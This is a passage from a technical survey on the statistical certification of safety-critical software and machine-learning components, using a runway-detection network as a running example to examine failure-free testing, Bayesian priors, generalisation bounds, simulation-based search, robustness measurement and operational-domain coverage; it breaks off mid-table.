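In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined ways around these numbers. They took a required failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission, ten times stricter than the last row of the table. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.1 million years. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and such systems usually cost too much to test more than ten copies.

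Reliability growth models extrapolate from the failures that engineers have already found and fixed. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input was 0.98 after engineers removed the first bug and 0.0008 after they removed the sixth. At ten inputs a second, the requirement was a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. Even if the trend held perfectly, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet that requirement, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years because it would cause failures so rarely.

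Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. With one input a day in service and a tenth of a second per test, the campaign would take 1.3 years. A landing function resembles this case if a whole approach counts as one input and a simulator can run it in a fraction of a second.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treats the failure rate itself as uncertain and updates a prior belief about it as data arrive. For an observer who starts with no opinion, they derived the chance that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t:

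t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is one half, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%. An observer must already have seen a billion failure-free hours to give even odds to a billion more.

Stronger prior beliefs would help, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that engineers could justify them. Suppose a company's development method has succeeded on all of its n previous projects. For an assessor who began with no view about the method's success rate, the expected probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the new product misses its target. The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software projects.

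A target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is strict but reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini point out that, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the subject and found their basic message still valid. They also explained that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the budget, since readers had often taken them to set a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. Cheap computing had made very long simulated campaigns possible, and the doubt was now about the test equipment and the oracle, the means of deciding whether each output was right. An oracle that misses one failure in ten thousand tests could invalidate a claimed failure probability of 10⁻⁵, however many tests engineers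 ran.

Standards differ on how much weight to give such tests. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, while recognising that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Adding prior evidence cautiously

Engineers usually know something about a component before they test it. They may have simulated it extensively or verified the equipment that protects it. Bayesian methods normally require this knowledge to be expressed as a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, but no evidence is that detailed. Engineers have to fill the gaps with assumptions, and when failures are rare, those assumptions can determine the answer.

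Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than some goal ε. Many priors fit that statement, and the method picks the one that gives the least support to the claim. To claim that p is below a looser bound b after n tests without failure, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the remaining 1 − θ at b. The assessor's confidence in the claim is then at least

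θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

For the runway detector, b = 10⁻⁴. If an assessor is 90% confident before any flight test that p is at most ε = 10⁻⁶, the odds in favour of the claim start at 9 to 1. 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the tests must multiply the odds by 2.1. Each successful approach multiplies them by (1 − ε)/(1 − b), about 1.0001, so the assessor needs about 7,550 successful approaches, a quarter of the classical number. With only 10% prior confidence, the tests must multiply the odds by 171, which takes about 51,900 approaches. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars, which needed 69 million miles with the strong prior, 275 million with the classical method and 476 million with the weak prior.

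The reduction in testing depends on a strong prior belief. An assessor who is 90% sure that the detector is a hundred times better than required has already accepted most of what the campaign was meant to establish. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from simulation, or from simple safety subsystems that use no machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. Verifying those subsystems supports a claim about the whole landing system but provides little evidence about the network. Zhao and colleagues say that justifying priors strong enough for the reliability now wanted of autonomous vehicles is an unsolved problem. Failure-free testing, however long, also cannot support a bound tighter than ε, because the assessor has offered no reason to believe in one.

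A single failure can eliminate the advantage. If the assessor also accepts that p cannot be below 10⁻⁹, since some failures are unavoidable, one failure in the runway example raises the number of approaches needed from 7,550 to about 123,000, far above the classical 47,400. This happens because being 90% confident that p is at most 10⁻⁶ is compatible with being 90% confident that p is almost zero, and a failure is strong evidence against p being almost zero. To avoid this increase, the assessor would need evidence about how the 90% is distributed over values of p below the goal.

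In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) show how much an invented prior can reduce the testing that a claim appears to need. Their example claim was that software has a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability as equally likely, the claim required 4,602 demands without failure. They then kept only the probability that this prior gives to each of three ranges of failure probability and assumed the worst within each range, which raised the requirement to 46,861. If one failure occurred during testing, the two requirements rose to 9,229 and 52,320 demands.

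The same comparison applies after engineers fix a fault. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing than to discard the old results and start counting again. Even that assumption may be too optimistic for a neural network, since retraining can alter every weight and create failures that the old version didn't have.

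For conventional software, the probability of perfection described earlier can also serve as prior evidence. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, write the probability of surviving n flights as

f + (1 − f)(1 − q)ⁿ,

where f is the probability of perfection and q is the failure probability per flight of software that has faults. The first term doesn't shrink however many flights the fleet makes. If development work justifies a high f, flight tests need only provide confidence for, say, the first six months of service with a small fleet, and each failure-free period then supports the next, longer one. For the runway detector f is zero, so with q = 10⁻⁴ the chance of 10,000 approaches without a miss is only 37%. The idea of expanding service in stages can still be useful, but it has to rest on a measured failure rate and on equipment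 that makes a miss tolerable.

### Counting images, flights and approaches

All these calculations assume independent tests, but images from one landing are far from independent. The published test set of Durand and colleagues contains 3,488 real images from 9 flights. Suppose, hypothetically, that a detector made no errors on these images. If each image counted as an independent test, the bound would be 1 − 0.05^(1/3488), or about 0.0009 per image. If each flight counted as one test, it would be 1 − 0.05^(1/9), or about 0.28 per flight. The per-flight bound is more comparable to a requirement per approach, and it is about 2,800 times the permitted 10⁻⁴.

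The test set is equivalent to somewhere between 9 and 3,488 independent tests. A rough rule from survey statistics divides the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per flight, here about 388, and ρ is the correlation between errors within a flight. If ρ is 0.01, the 3,488 images are equivalent to about 720 independent ones. If ρ is 0.1, they are equivalent to about 88, and the bound is about 0.03 per image. A test set without errors can't be used to estimate ρ, because there are no errors to check for clustering.

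Durand and colleagues accounted for this dependence by not splitting any landing sequence between the training and test sets, since near-copies of training images in the test set would make the detector look better than it is. Dependence also matters when counting tests. To tighten a bound on the probability of failure per approach, developers need more landings in different conditions, and a higher frame rate barely helps.

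Failures of ordinary software cluster too. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several reasons: successive inputs can stay in a region where the software fails, a first failure can corrupt the software's internal state, and conditions can grow steadily harder. The paper adds a second unknown to conservative Bayesian inference, the probability that one failure follows another.

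In one example, an assessor was 75% confident that the failure probability was at most 10⁻⁵ and wanted to claim that it was at most 10⁻⁴. When the assessor assumed that the test results were independent, every success raised confidence in the claim. When the assessor allowed some chance that the results were positively correlated, confidence rose at first and then fell, even though the system never failed.

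Confidence in a system can eventually fall as it passes more tests. A good but imperfect system should eventually fail if the tests are really independent, so after a long enough run without failure, it becomes more plausible that the tests were all easy in the same way or that the oracle was missing failures. This decline is a worst case over all the priors that fit the assessor's beliefs, so it isn't a forecast for a typical campaign. Still, it means that past some point, developers gain more by checking the oracle and varying the tests than by adding similar ones.

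Records can also be too coarse. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied logs that record when a classifier failed but not whether the failure was a false alarm or a missed danger. They found that assessors who try to use such logs cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A log for the runway detector should therefore record missed runways separately from motorways mistaken for runways.

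### Bounds from test data and from training data

Machine learning theorists call statements of this kind generalisation bounds. Like the Vapnik–Chervonenkis result described earlier, they limit a model's error on new data to its observed error plus a margin. The margin depends heavily on whether the error was observed on fresh data or on the data used to develop the model.

For fresh data, the standard tool is Hoeffding's inequality. If a fixed network has observed error rate e on n independent test cases, then with 95% confidence its true error is at most

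e + √(ln 20 / 2n).

With 29,956 cases and no errors, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.007, seventy times the 10⁻⁴ from the zero-failure formula. The inequality must also hold for error rates near one half, where chance variation is greatest, so its bound is loose when failures are rare. Reducing its margin to 10⁻⁴ would take about 150 million cases. It is more useful for averages of bounded quantities, such as an error in runway position capped at some maximum, where the zero-failure formula doesn't apply.

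A bound based on training data has to hold for every network that training might have produced. If there are M such networks, the margin becomes √(ln(20M) / 2n). A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has M = 2^(32,000,000) possible settings. With the 23,442 real images that Durand and colleagues trained on, the margin would be about 22, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

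Capacity bounds, such as the one by Vapnik and Chervonenkis, replace M with a measure of how flexibly the family of networks can fit data. PAC-Bayes bounds (from "probably approximately correct") instead measure how far training moved the network from a starting point. Engineers choose a distribution P over the weights before seeing the data, and training yields another distribution, Q. One common form of the margin is

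√[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n / 0.05)) / 2n],

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if Q equals P and grows as they separate. A network that learned little beyond its starting point gets a small margin, however many weights it has.

This is a real improvement but still too weak here. For a margin of 0.1 with 23,442 images, KL must stay below about 460, which corresponds to about 660 bits, while the weights contain 32 million bits. A sharper form for networks with no training errors has a margin of roughly (KL + ln(2√n / 0.05))/n. Even if KL were zero, meaning the network learned nothing from the images, the margin would be 0.0004, four times the permitted failure probability. In addition, the guarantee applies to a network whose weights are drawn at random from Q, so developers need a further argument for the single fixed network they install.

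Delseny and colleagues note that most of the older bounds fail to explain why deep networks perform well, because the margin they add to the measured error is so large at practical sample sizes. These bounds are loose because the theory uses too little information about the network, so a loose bound isn't evidence that the network is bad. Testing a frozen model on a fresh test set provides the missing information far more easily.

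### Using the same test set twice

That advantage disappears if developers use the test set to build or choose the network. Suppose they test 20 candidate detectors on the same 29,956 independent approaches, and each detector has a true failure probability of exactly 10⁻⁴. Each has a 5% chance of passing without a failure. If the candidates fail independently of one another, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the developers present only that one, its test result doesn't justify 95% confidence that its failure probability is below 10⁻⁴.

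If the 20 attempts are declared in advance, dividing the permitted 5% among them only doubles the requirement, to about 59,900 approaches. The same correction works if developers build the candidates one after another and learn only that each has failed, because the results then can't change which candidate comes next. If they instead receive a score with 100 possible values after each attempt and use it to design the next network, 20 rounds can lead to about 10³⁸ different networks. Dividing the 5% among all of these raises the requirement to about 900,000 approaches. This is a worst case, because real developers won't explore most of those possibilities, but an authority can't easily tell how much the scores influenced the designs.

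Durand and colleagues give the test set to a separate certification team and keep the images from developers, so the developers cannot train on them directly. The team still gives developers evaluation results and may describe the general characteristics of the failures. Developers need this feedback to improve the detector, but it makes later scores on the same images less trustworthy. The certification team also keeps part of every new batch of flight data. If it held some of those flights back until the network was final and used them for a single decision, the simple bound would apply again, but a claim of 10⁻⁴ would require another 29,956 approaches.

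## Finding rare failures with simulation and statistical search

A simulator removes most of the cost of flying each test approach, but random testing is still slow when failures are rare. If the runway detector fails on one approach in 10,000, a million random runs produce about 100 failures, enough to estimate the failure rate with a relative standard error of about 1/√100, or 10%. Most of the other 999,900 runs are easy landings on which the detector was unlikely to fail. At one second per run, the test takes nearly 12 days, and engineers have to repeat it whenever they retrain the network.

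Testers can estimate a failure rate just as precisely with far fewer simulation runs if they test difficult conditions more often than those conditions occur in service and then correct the estimate for the difference in frequency.

### Importance sampling

Let p(x) be the probability of meeting conditions x in service, and let f(x) be 1 if the detector fails in those conditions and 0 if it doesn't. Plain random testing draws conditions from p and averages f. Importance sampling draws them from a different distribution q, called the proposal, and gives each run the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x). From n runs, the estimated failure probability is

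(1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ).

Conditions that appear fifty times as often in the tests as in service therefore count for a fiftieth.

Suppose 1% of approaches have low sun, and the detector fails on 1% of those and on no others. Its failure probability is 10⁻⁴. With 1,000 runs, the two methods compare as follows:

- Plain sampling: 10 runs in low sun and 0.1 expected failures, so most campaigns see none.
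- Half the runs in low sun: 5 expected failures, each with weight 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, giving 5 × 0.02/1,000 = 10⁻⁴.

Plain sampling would need 50,000 runs to produce five failures.

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) explains that the ideal proposal distribution would contain only failures, in the proportions in which they occur in service. Every weight would then equal the failure probability, so engineers could find that probability from a single run. But they could build this distribution only if they already knew where the detector fails.

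A poor proposal can miss a failure region. Suppose the detector also fails on 10% of night approaches to a wet runway, which make up 0.5% of approaches in service. The true failure probability is then 6 × 10⁻⁴. If the proposal never includes wet runways at night, the estimate stays at about 10⁻⁴, and the data contain no sign of the error.

If the proposal distribution includes wet nights once in 10,000 runs, the estimate is correct on average, but almost every individual campaign gets it wrong. About 99% of 1,000-run campaigns contain no wet-night failure, and their estimates are typically six times too low. In the other 1%, a single failure with a weight of 50 raises the estimate to about 0.05, which is more than eighty times too high.

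Engineers can prevent such jumps by drawing half of the runs from the service distribution, which keeps every weight at or below 2. Those runs find wet-night failures no faster than plain random testing would, so reducing the number of runs depends on knowing roughly which conditions cause failures.

### Bayesian safety validation

Moss and colleagues designed a method that learns where to look as the campaign proceeds. They developed it with Xwing, the company behind the runway detector of Durand and colleagues, and in 2023 it was supplementing conventional DO-178C work in the FAA certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft. The method has five steps:

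1. **Parameterise the ODD.** Engineers describe each test case by a few numbers. Moss and colleagues used two: the glide slope, which is the angle of descent, from 1 to 7 degrees, and the distance to the runway, from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. They assumed that glide slopes cluster around 3 degrees and that the aircraft needs a detection more often as it gets closer.
2. **Run the component.** The flight simulator X-Plane draws the view from that position, the network processes the image, and the program records whether it missed the runway.
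3. **Fit a surrogate.** A Gaussian process, a statistical model that interpolates between known results, predicts the chance of failure at every untested point. It also gives an uncertainty, which grows with distance from the tested points.
4. **Choose the next points.** The algorithm picks one point where the surrogate is most uncertain, one near the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one inside the predicted failure region. It favours conditions that are common in service, although for the first two choices this preference fades as the search goes on. It then returns to step 2.
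5. **Estimate the failure probability.** After the last round, the surrogate classifies each point on a 500 × 500 grid as a success or a failure. The estimate is the share of the grid's service probability that lies on failure points.

The search ran the runway detector 999 times, in 333 rounds of three, and found 571 failures. Random sampling would have found about six. In each of the 571, the detector actually missed the runway in the simulator, so developers can study the failure even if the surrogate is inaccurate.

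The failure probability in step 5 depends on the surrogate. Moss and colleagues checked their estimates on three artificial problems with known answers, and after 999 runs the estimates were within 1% of the true values. Four simpler ways of choosing the points, combined with the same surrogate, gave errors from 0.3% to 58%.

They also tried the three kinds of point separately, on a problem with two unconnected failure regions and a limit of 90 runs. Searching only near the boundary gave an error of 94%, because it can keep refining the edge of one region without finding the other. Exploring only the uncertain areas gave an error of 4.4%, and combining all three kinds gave 3.6%. Most of the protection against missing a region therefore came from exploration, which becomes harder as the number of parameters grows.

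Adaptive stress testing searches for sequences of events rather than single sets of conditions. A reinforcement learning algorithm chooses a disturbance at each moment of a simulation and receives a larger reward for likely sequences that end in failure. Durand and colleagues note that the approach is limited to systems that make a series of decisions and that nobody had extended it to networks processing single images. It therefore suits a whole landing system better than a detector. It produces examples of likely failures, but these alone aren't enough to estimate a failure probability.

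### The runway estimate of 5.8 × 10⁻³

Durand and colleagues were the first to build Bayesian safety validation into a complete certification argument. They described the operational design domain by glide slope and distance, and estimated a failure probability of 5.8 × 10⁻³, which is 58 times their limit of 10⁻⁴ per approach. They deliberately stopped the search early, after 33 rounds, to illustrate what an applicant can do when a component falls short. The applicant could improve the network in the regions where it fails. Alternatively, the applicant could activate the detector only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, which they said would bring the failure probability within the limit.

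The number is best treated as illustrative. Moss and colleagues report the same 5.8 × 10⁻³ after ten times as many rounds, with different assumptions about glide slope and distance, and Durand and colleagues do not explain the match. Also, each simulated case is a single image, but the limit applies to a whole approach, and a detector that misses the runway at 3 miles may still find it at 2.

The figure of 5.8 × 10⁻³ is only the surrogate's best estimate, and even a well-founded estimate is not a confidence bound. For systems that behave randomly, Moss and colleagues calculate an approximate 99% interval from the observed runs and their weights. They give no interval for the runway detector, and one calculated this way could not account for a failure region that no run had reached.

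Using the surrogate for untested regions means assuming that nearby conditions give similar results. This is reasonable if failures form large patches, such as every image beyond a certain distance, but a claim of 10⁻⁴ also requires ruling out small patches. With the distributions of Durand and colleagues, and the detector active only within 2 nautical miles, a failure region a hundredth of a degree wide and about 20 metres long could account for the entire 10⁻⁴ if it lay close to the runway on a 3-degree glide slope. A search of 99 runs can't rule out such a region except by assumption.

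Two parameters leave out much of what makes landings difficult. If low sun causes failures but the sun's position isn't a parameter, the search can't vary it. Durand and colleagues mention roll angle, elevation, location and time of day as further dimensions. A grid with 500 points along each of six dimensions would have about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ points, and Moss and colleagues accept that their grid may not scale. The time to fit the surrogate also grows with the cube of the number of runs.

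The 2-mile restriction makes engineering sense, provided that other equipment guides the aircraft further out. About 18% of the assumed cases lie beyond 2 miles, and for the restriction to work, those cases must contain more than 98% of the estimated failure probability. But the engineers would be choosing the boundary based on where the detector failed, so the same runs can't show that the remaining domain is safe. Reusing them would be the same mistake as choosing the best of several detectors on one test set and then quoting its score on that set. The applicant would have to set the new boundary and then collect fresh approaches within it, about 30,000 without a failure for 95% confidence that the failure probability per approach is below 10⁻⁴. Simulated approaches would count only to the extent that the simulator matches reality.

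### RoMA and gRoMA

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, would prevent this kind of adjustment by having an authority set the requirements before anyone measures the system. They argue that laws such as the EU's AI Act require developers to show that high-risk systems are safe without stating what failure probability is acceptable. They treat the acceptable risk as a value judgement that measurement cannot settle. In their scheme, the authority publishes a maximum failure probability and the range of disturbances, such as noise or glare, that the system must withstand. The developer then tests the system against both.

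For the tests, Levy and Perl use two existing tools that need no access to a network's weights. RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) examines one image at a time:

1. It creates many random variations of the image within the permitted disturbance.
2. It runs the network on each variation and records the highest score given to any wrong answer.
3. It applies the Anderson–Darling test to check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, it stretches or compresses the scale with a Box–Cox transformation and tests them again.
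4. It uses the fitted curve to calculate the probability that a wrong answer's score crosses the failure threshold.

RoMA gives no result if its transformation fails to make the scores normally distributed, according to the paper that introduced it (*RoMA*, 2021). The second tool, gRoMA, averages RoMA's results over a sample of images from one category, then uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound how far that average may be from the category's true value.

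Step 4 can produce very small probabilities from very few runs. Suppose the wrong-answer scores for 1,000 variations average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the network fails if a score reaches 0.50. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so if the scores follow a normal curve, the probability of reaching it is about 10⁻⁹. But 1,000 samples from a normal distribution rarely reach four standard deviations, and beyond that point the estimate depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. With a standard deviation of 0.06, the same calculation gives 3 × 10⁻⁷, about 300 times as much.

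A separate cause of failure would distort the estimate more. Suppose one variation in 10,000 causes a failure by placing a patch of glare over the part of the runway that the network relies on. A sample of 1,000 variations has a 90% chance of including no such case. The scores could then pass the normality test, and the calculated failure probability of 10⁻⁹ would be 100,000 times too low. The Anderson–Darling test gives extra weight to the tails of a distribution, but it can't check a part of the tail from which it has no samples. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling may miss a narrow failure region and so lead to an unsafe system being certified.

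Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) tested the category-level tool, *gRoMA*, on an image classifier, using 100 images for each of ten classes. Each class took less than 21 minutes, and the robustness scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes. These scores can exceed the network's ordinary accuracy of 93.7% because gRoMA skips every image that the network already gets wrong. A failure probability for the runway detector would have to include the runways it misses without added disturbance.

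The 2023 study also allowed a wide margin of error, 5 percentage points for each average, or 500 times the runway detector's limit of 10⁻⁴. It calculated that the chance of a larger error was below 0.16% for every class. The calculation used Hoeffding's inequality, which requires limits that no individual score can fall outside. Every score must lie between 0% and 100%, but Levy and colleagues assumed that the scores were normally distributed and used a narrower range of five standard deviations on either side of the mean.

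Under the standard formula, the 0.16% figure for ships implies a standard deviation of nearly 3 points around an average half a point below the maximum, so the distribution can't be normal. With the limits that are certain, the inequality shows only that the true score has at most a 61% chance of being more than 5 points lower.

Levy and Perl illustrate their scheme with a camera for emergency braking and a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but they report no measurements. They say developers can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the required number of images in advance, but they don't give the number. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ per image and 99% confidence, it is ln(100)/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. At a million images a second, the test would take 73,000 years. The inequality also covers only the error from the choice of images, and errors in the fitted tails would add to it.

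If the scores fail the normality test, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of disturbances until they pass and listing what the certificate leaves out. The list discloses the gap, but the excluded disturbances will still occur in service. Narrowing the range also gives up the scheme's main advantage, because the results now influence the range.

### Checking the statistics against exact counts

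Levy and Perl cite a comparison with exact counting as evidence that RoMA is accurate. They say that on ACAS Xu networks with 300 neurons, RoMA's estimates differed from the exact values by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes, while exact counting took hours.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm for exact counting. A proof tool checks whether a region of inputs contains any failures and whether it contains any successes. If it contains both, the algorithm splits the region in half and checks each part. Eventually every part contains only failures or only successes, and the failure rate is the share of the input space in the failing parts. Marzari and colleagues proved that exact counting is as hard as counting every solution to a 3-SAT problem, which is believed to be harder than finding one.

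The original comparison, by Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, differs from Levy and Perl's account of it:

| Network | Exact failure rate | RoMA's estimate | Time for exact counting | Time for RoMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 2 inputs | 20.88% | 20.76% | 13 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Synthetic, 2 inputs | 55.44% | 54.44% | 6 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Synthetic, 2 inputs | 68.20% | 67.94% | 4 minutes | 8 minutes |
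| Synthetic, 5 inputs | 10.60% | 9.64% | 44 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Synthetic, 5 inputs | 50.33% | 50.48% | 62 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Synthetic, 5 inputs | 95.35% | 95.41% | 59 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Synthetic, 10 inputs | No result | 77.22% | Stopped after 24 hours | 8 minutes |
| Five ACAS Xu networks | No result | 0.82–2.79% | Stopped after 24 hours | 10–15 minutes |

Exact counting finished on only six synthetic networks, each with 64 neurons. It produced no result for any of the ACAS Xu networks, so the study had no exact values to compare with RoMA's estimates for them. The figure of under 16 minutes comes from those ACAS Xu runs. On the six synthetic networks, where both methods finished, exact counting took 4 to 62 minutes and was faster than RoMA on two.

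The 1% is an absolute difference, measured in percentage points, and the largest is between 55.44% and 54.44%. RoMA's largest relative error is a 9% underestimate, for the network that fails on 10.60% of inputs. An error of one percentage point is small compared with a failure rate of 50%, but it is a hundred times the runway detector's limit.

The comparison is also a weak test of fitted tails, because failures were common on all six networks. At such rates, an engineer could count the failures among 10,000 random samples, without fitting a normal curve, and usually get within one percentage point of the true rate. Failures were also frequent enough to count directly in the 2025 study's similar check on a language model that classifies film reviews. The model's scores under typing errors were not normally distributed, yet RoMA estimated that 94.44% of altered inputs kept the correct classification,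 and an exhaustive count gave 94.61%.

There is some indirect support for RoMA's estimates on the ACAS Xu networks. Marzari and colleagues had used a randomised method to calculate intervals for the same five networks with at least 99% confidence. RoMA's estimates fall inside all five intervals, though always near the lower end. For one network, the estimate is 2.79% and the interval runs from 2.35% to 5.22%. These intervals are too wide to reveal an error of half a percentage point.

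### Guaranteed bounds without sampling

Newer proof methods can supply the reference values that the comparison lacked. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) combines bound propagation with a probability distribution over the inputs. Like the monotonicity analysis of Ducoffe and colleagues, its algorithm splits the input space into smaller and smaller pieces to narrow a lower and an upper bound, but it weights each piece by its probability instead of its volume. Both bounds on the failure probability are guaranteed to hold for the given network and distribution, and engineers can stop whenever the gap between them is small enough.

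The algorithm's authors tested it on the ACAS Xu property that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option, with every input equally likely:

| Network | Bounds after 1 minute | Bounds after 1 hour | Exact rate | Time for exact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% | 8 hours 46 minutes |
| 4,9 | 0.00–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% | 12 hours 21 minutes |
| 5,8 | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% | 4 hours 35 minutes |

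The exact rates come from a counting tool faster than the one used in the RoMA study, so researchers could now test RoMA on ACAS Xu networks and at failure rates well below 10%. The most favourable result in the table, an upper bound of 0.29%, is still far from certification targets, at 29 times the runway detector's limit.

Boetius and colleagues ran their algorithm on an ordinary desktop computer without a graphics processor, so better hardware should narrow the bounds. The limit on the number of inputs is harder to overcome. On a benchmark built from US census data, the algorithm handled up to seven inputs in less than half an hour but exceeded its one-hour limit with eight. The runway detector takes in a whole image, in which each pixel is an input. Engineers could instead describe the image by glide slope and distance, as Durand and colleagues did, but the proof tool would then need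 a mathematical model of how the simulator turns those two numbers into pixels.

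## Whether the test conditions represent real operation

A bound from a test campaign applies to the mix of conditions tested. If aircraft meet different conditions in service, or the same conditions in different proportions, the bound can be wrong even when the statistics are right. Machine learning researchers call this distribution shift.

An inequality limits how much harm a shift can do. Let P be the distribution of conditions in operation and Q the distribution in testing. The total variation distance between them, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of conditions. The conditions in which the runway detector fails form one such set, so

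|failure probability in operation − failure probability in testing| ≤ TV(P, Q).

This inequality rarely helps when the limit is as small as 10⁻⁴. Suppose the detector's failure probability in testing is 5 × 10⁻⁵, half its limit, and the distance is only 0.01. In the worst case, the detector fails in all of the 1% of conditions that the tests left out, and its failure probability in operation is 0.01005, about a hundred times the limit. To establish from the inequality alone that the detector meets its limit, engineers would have to show that the distance is below 5 × 10⁻⁵.

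### Adjusting for fog

Engineers can do better if they know where the failures occur. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, divide the operational design domain (ODD) into groups of conditions, multiply the failure probability in each group by the group's share of operation, and add up the results. Suppose the detector fails on one in 100,000 approaches in clear weather and on one in 500 in fog:

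| Conditions in service | Calculation | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 95% clear, 5% fog | 0.95 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.05 × 2 × 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 90% clear, 10% fog | 0.90 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.10 × 2 × 10⁻³ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 95% clear, 5% fog, but thicker | 0.95 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.05 × 4 × 10⁻³ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

In the first row, fog accounts for 5% of approaches and over 90% of failures, so doubling its share of approaches nearly doubles the overall failure probability. The distance between the first two rows is 0.05, so the inequality alone would allow the failure probability to rise by up to 0.05, about 500 times more than it actually does.

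The third row shows how the method can give a wrong result. Suppose the detector misses the runway on 1% of approaches in thick fog and never in thinner fog. If a fifth of the foggy test approaches were in thick fog, the measured failure probability in fog is 2 × 10⁻³. If two fifths of the foggy approaches in service are in thick fog, the true probability is 4 × 10⁻³, although the overall share of foggy approaches has not changed. The calculation therefore needs the right mix of conditions within each group as well as the right share for each group.

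The shares must also be shares of approaches. Weather records give the share of hours with fog, which may differ from the share of approaches flown in fog, because fog often forms around dawn, when an airport may be busier or quieter than average.

Each group also needs its own tests. If there are no failures, it takes about 1,500 foggy approaches to support a bound of 2 × 10⁻³ and about 300,000 clear ones to support 10⁻⁵. Two 95% bounds are only guaranteed to hold together with 90% confidence. Testing the whole domain directly against a bound of 10⁻⁴ takes 29,956 approaches. Dividing the domain doesn't necessarily save tests, but it lets engineers recalculate the overall bound when the weather or the route network changes.

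### Writing down the ODD

An ODD usually starts as a table of parameters and their permitted ranges. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a standard language for writing these tables, with separate tables for the whole system and its ML component.

Defining operating conditions only by a range for each parameter allows combinations that never occur. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these ranges from the relations between parameters, such as how landing speed depends on weather and visibility. Experts can often state the ranges, but many of the relations are almost impossible to define beforehand. Drawing the smallest convex shape around recorded data doesn't solve this, because the shape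 may include conditions outside the true domain.

Christensen and colleagues instead place a bell-shaped curve on each recorded condition. Its score is 1 at that point and falls towards 0 with distance. Scores from several records combine as

1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₙ),

so a condition that scores 0.6 from one record and 0.5 from another gets 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A condition belongs to the ODD if its combined score reaches a threshold, which engineers set from held-out records and a stated tolerance for wrongly excluding valid conditions. If a record known to lie outside the domain scores too high, the algorithm narrows the nearby curves.

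The method merges near-identical records, and how often a condition occurred doesn't affect the boundary. The result describes the conditions under which the component may operate, but not how often each one arises.

### Covering combinations

The European regulator, EASA, expects test data to be both complete, meaning that they reach every relevant part of the ODD, and representative, meaning that they do so in the right proportions. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, tried to measure completeness for VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises aircraft to climb or descend. They cut each of its five inputs into intervals, or bins, and counted the combinations:

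| Step | Combinations |
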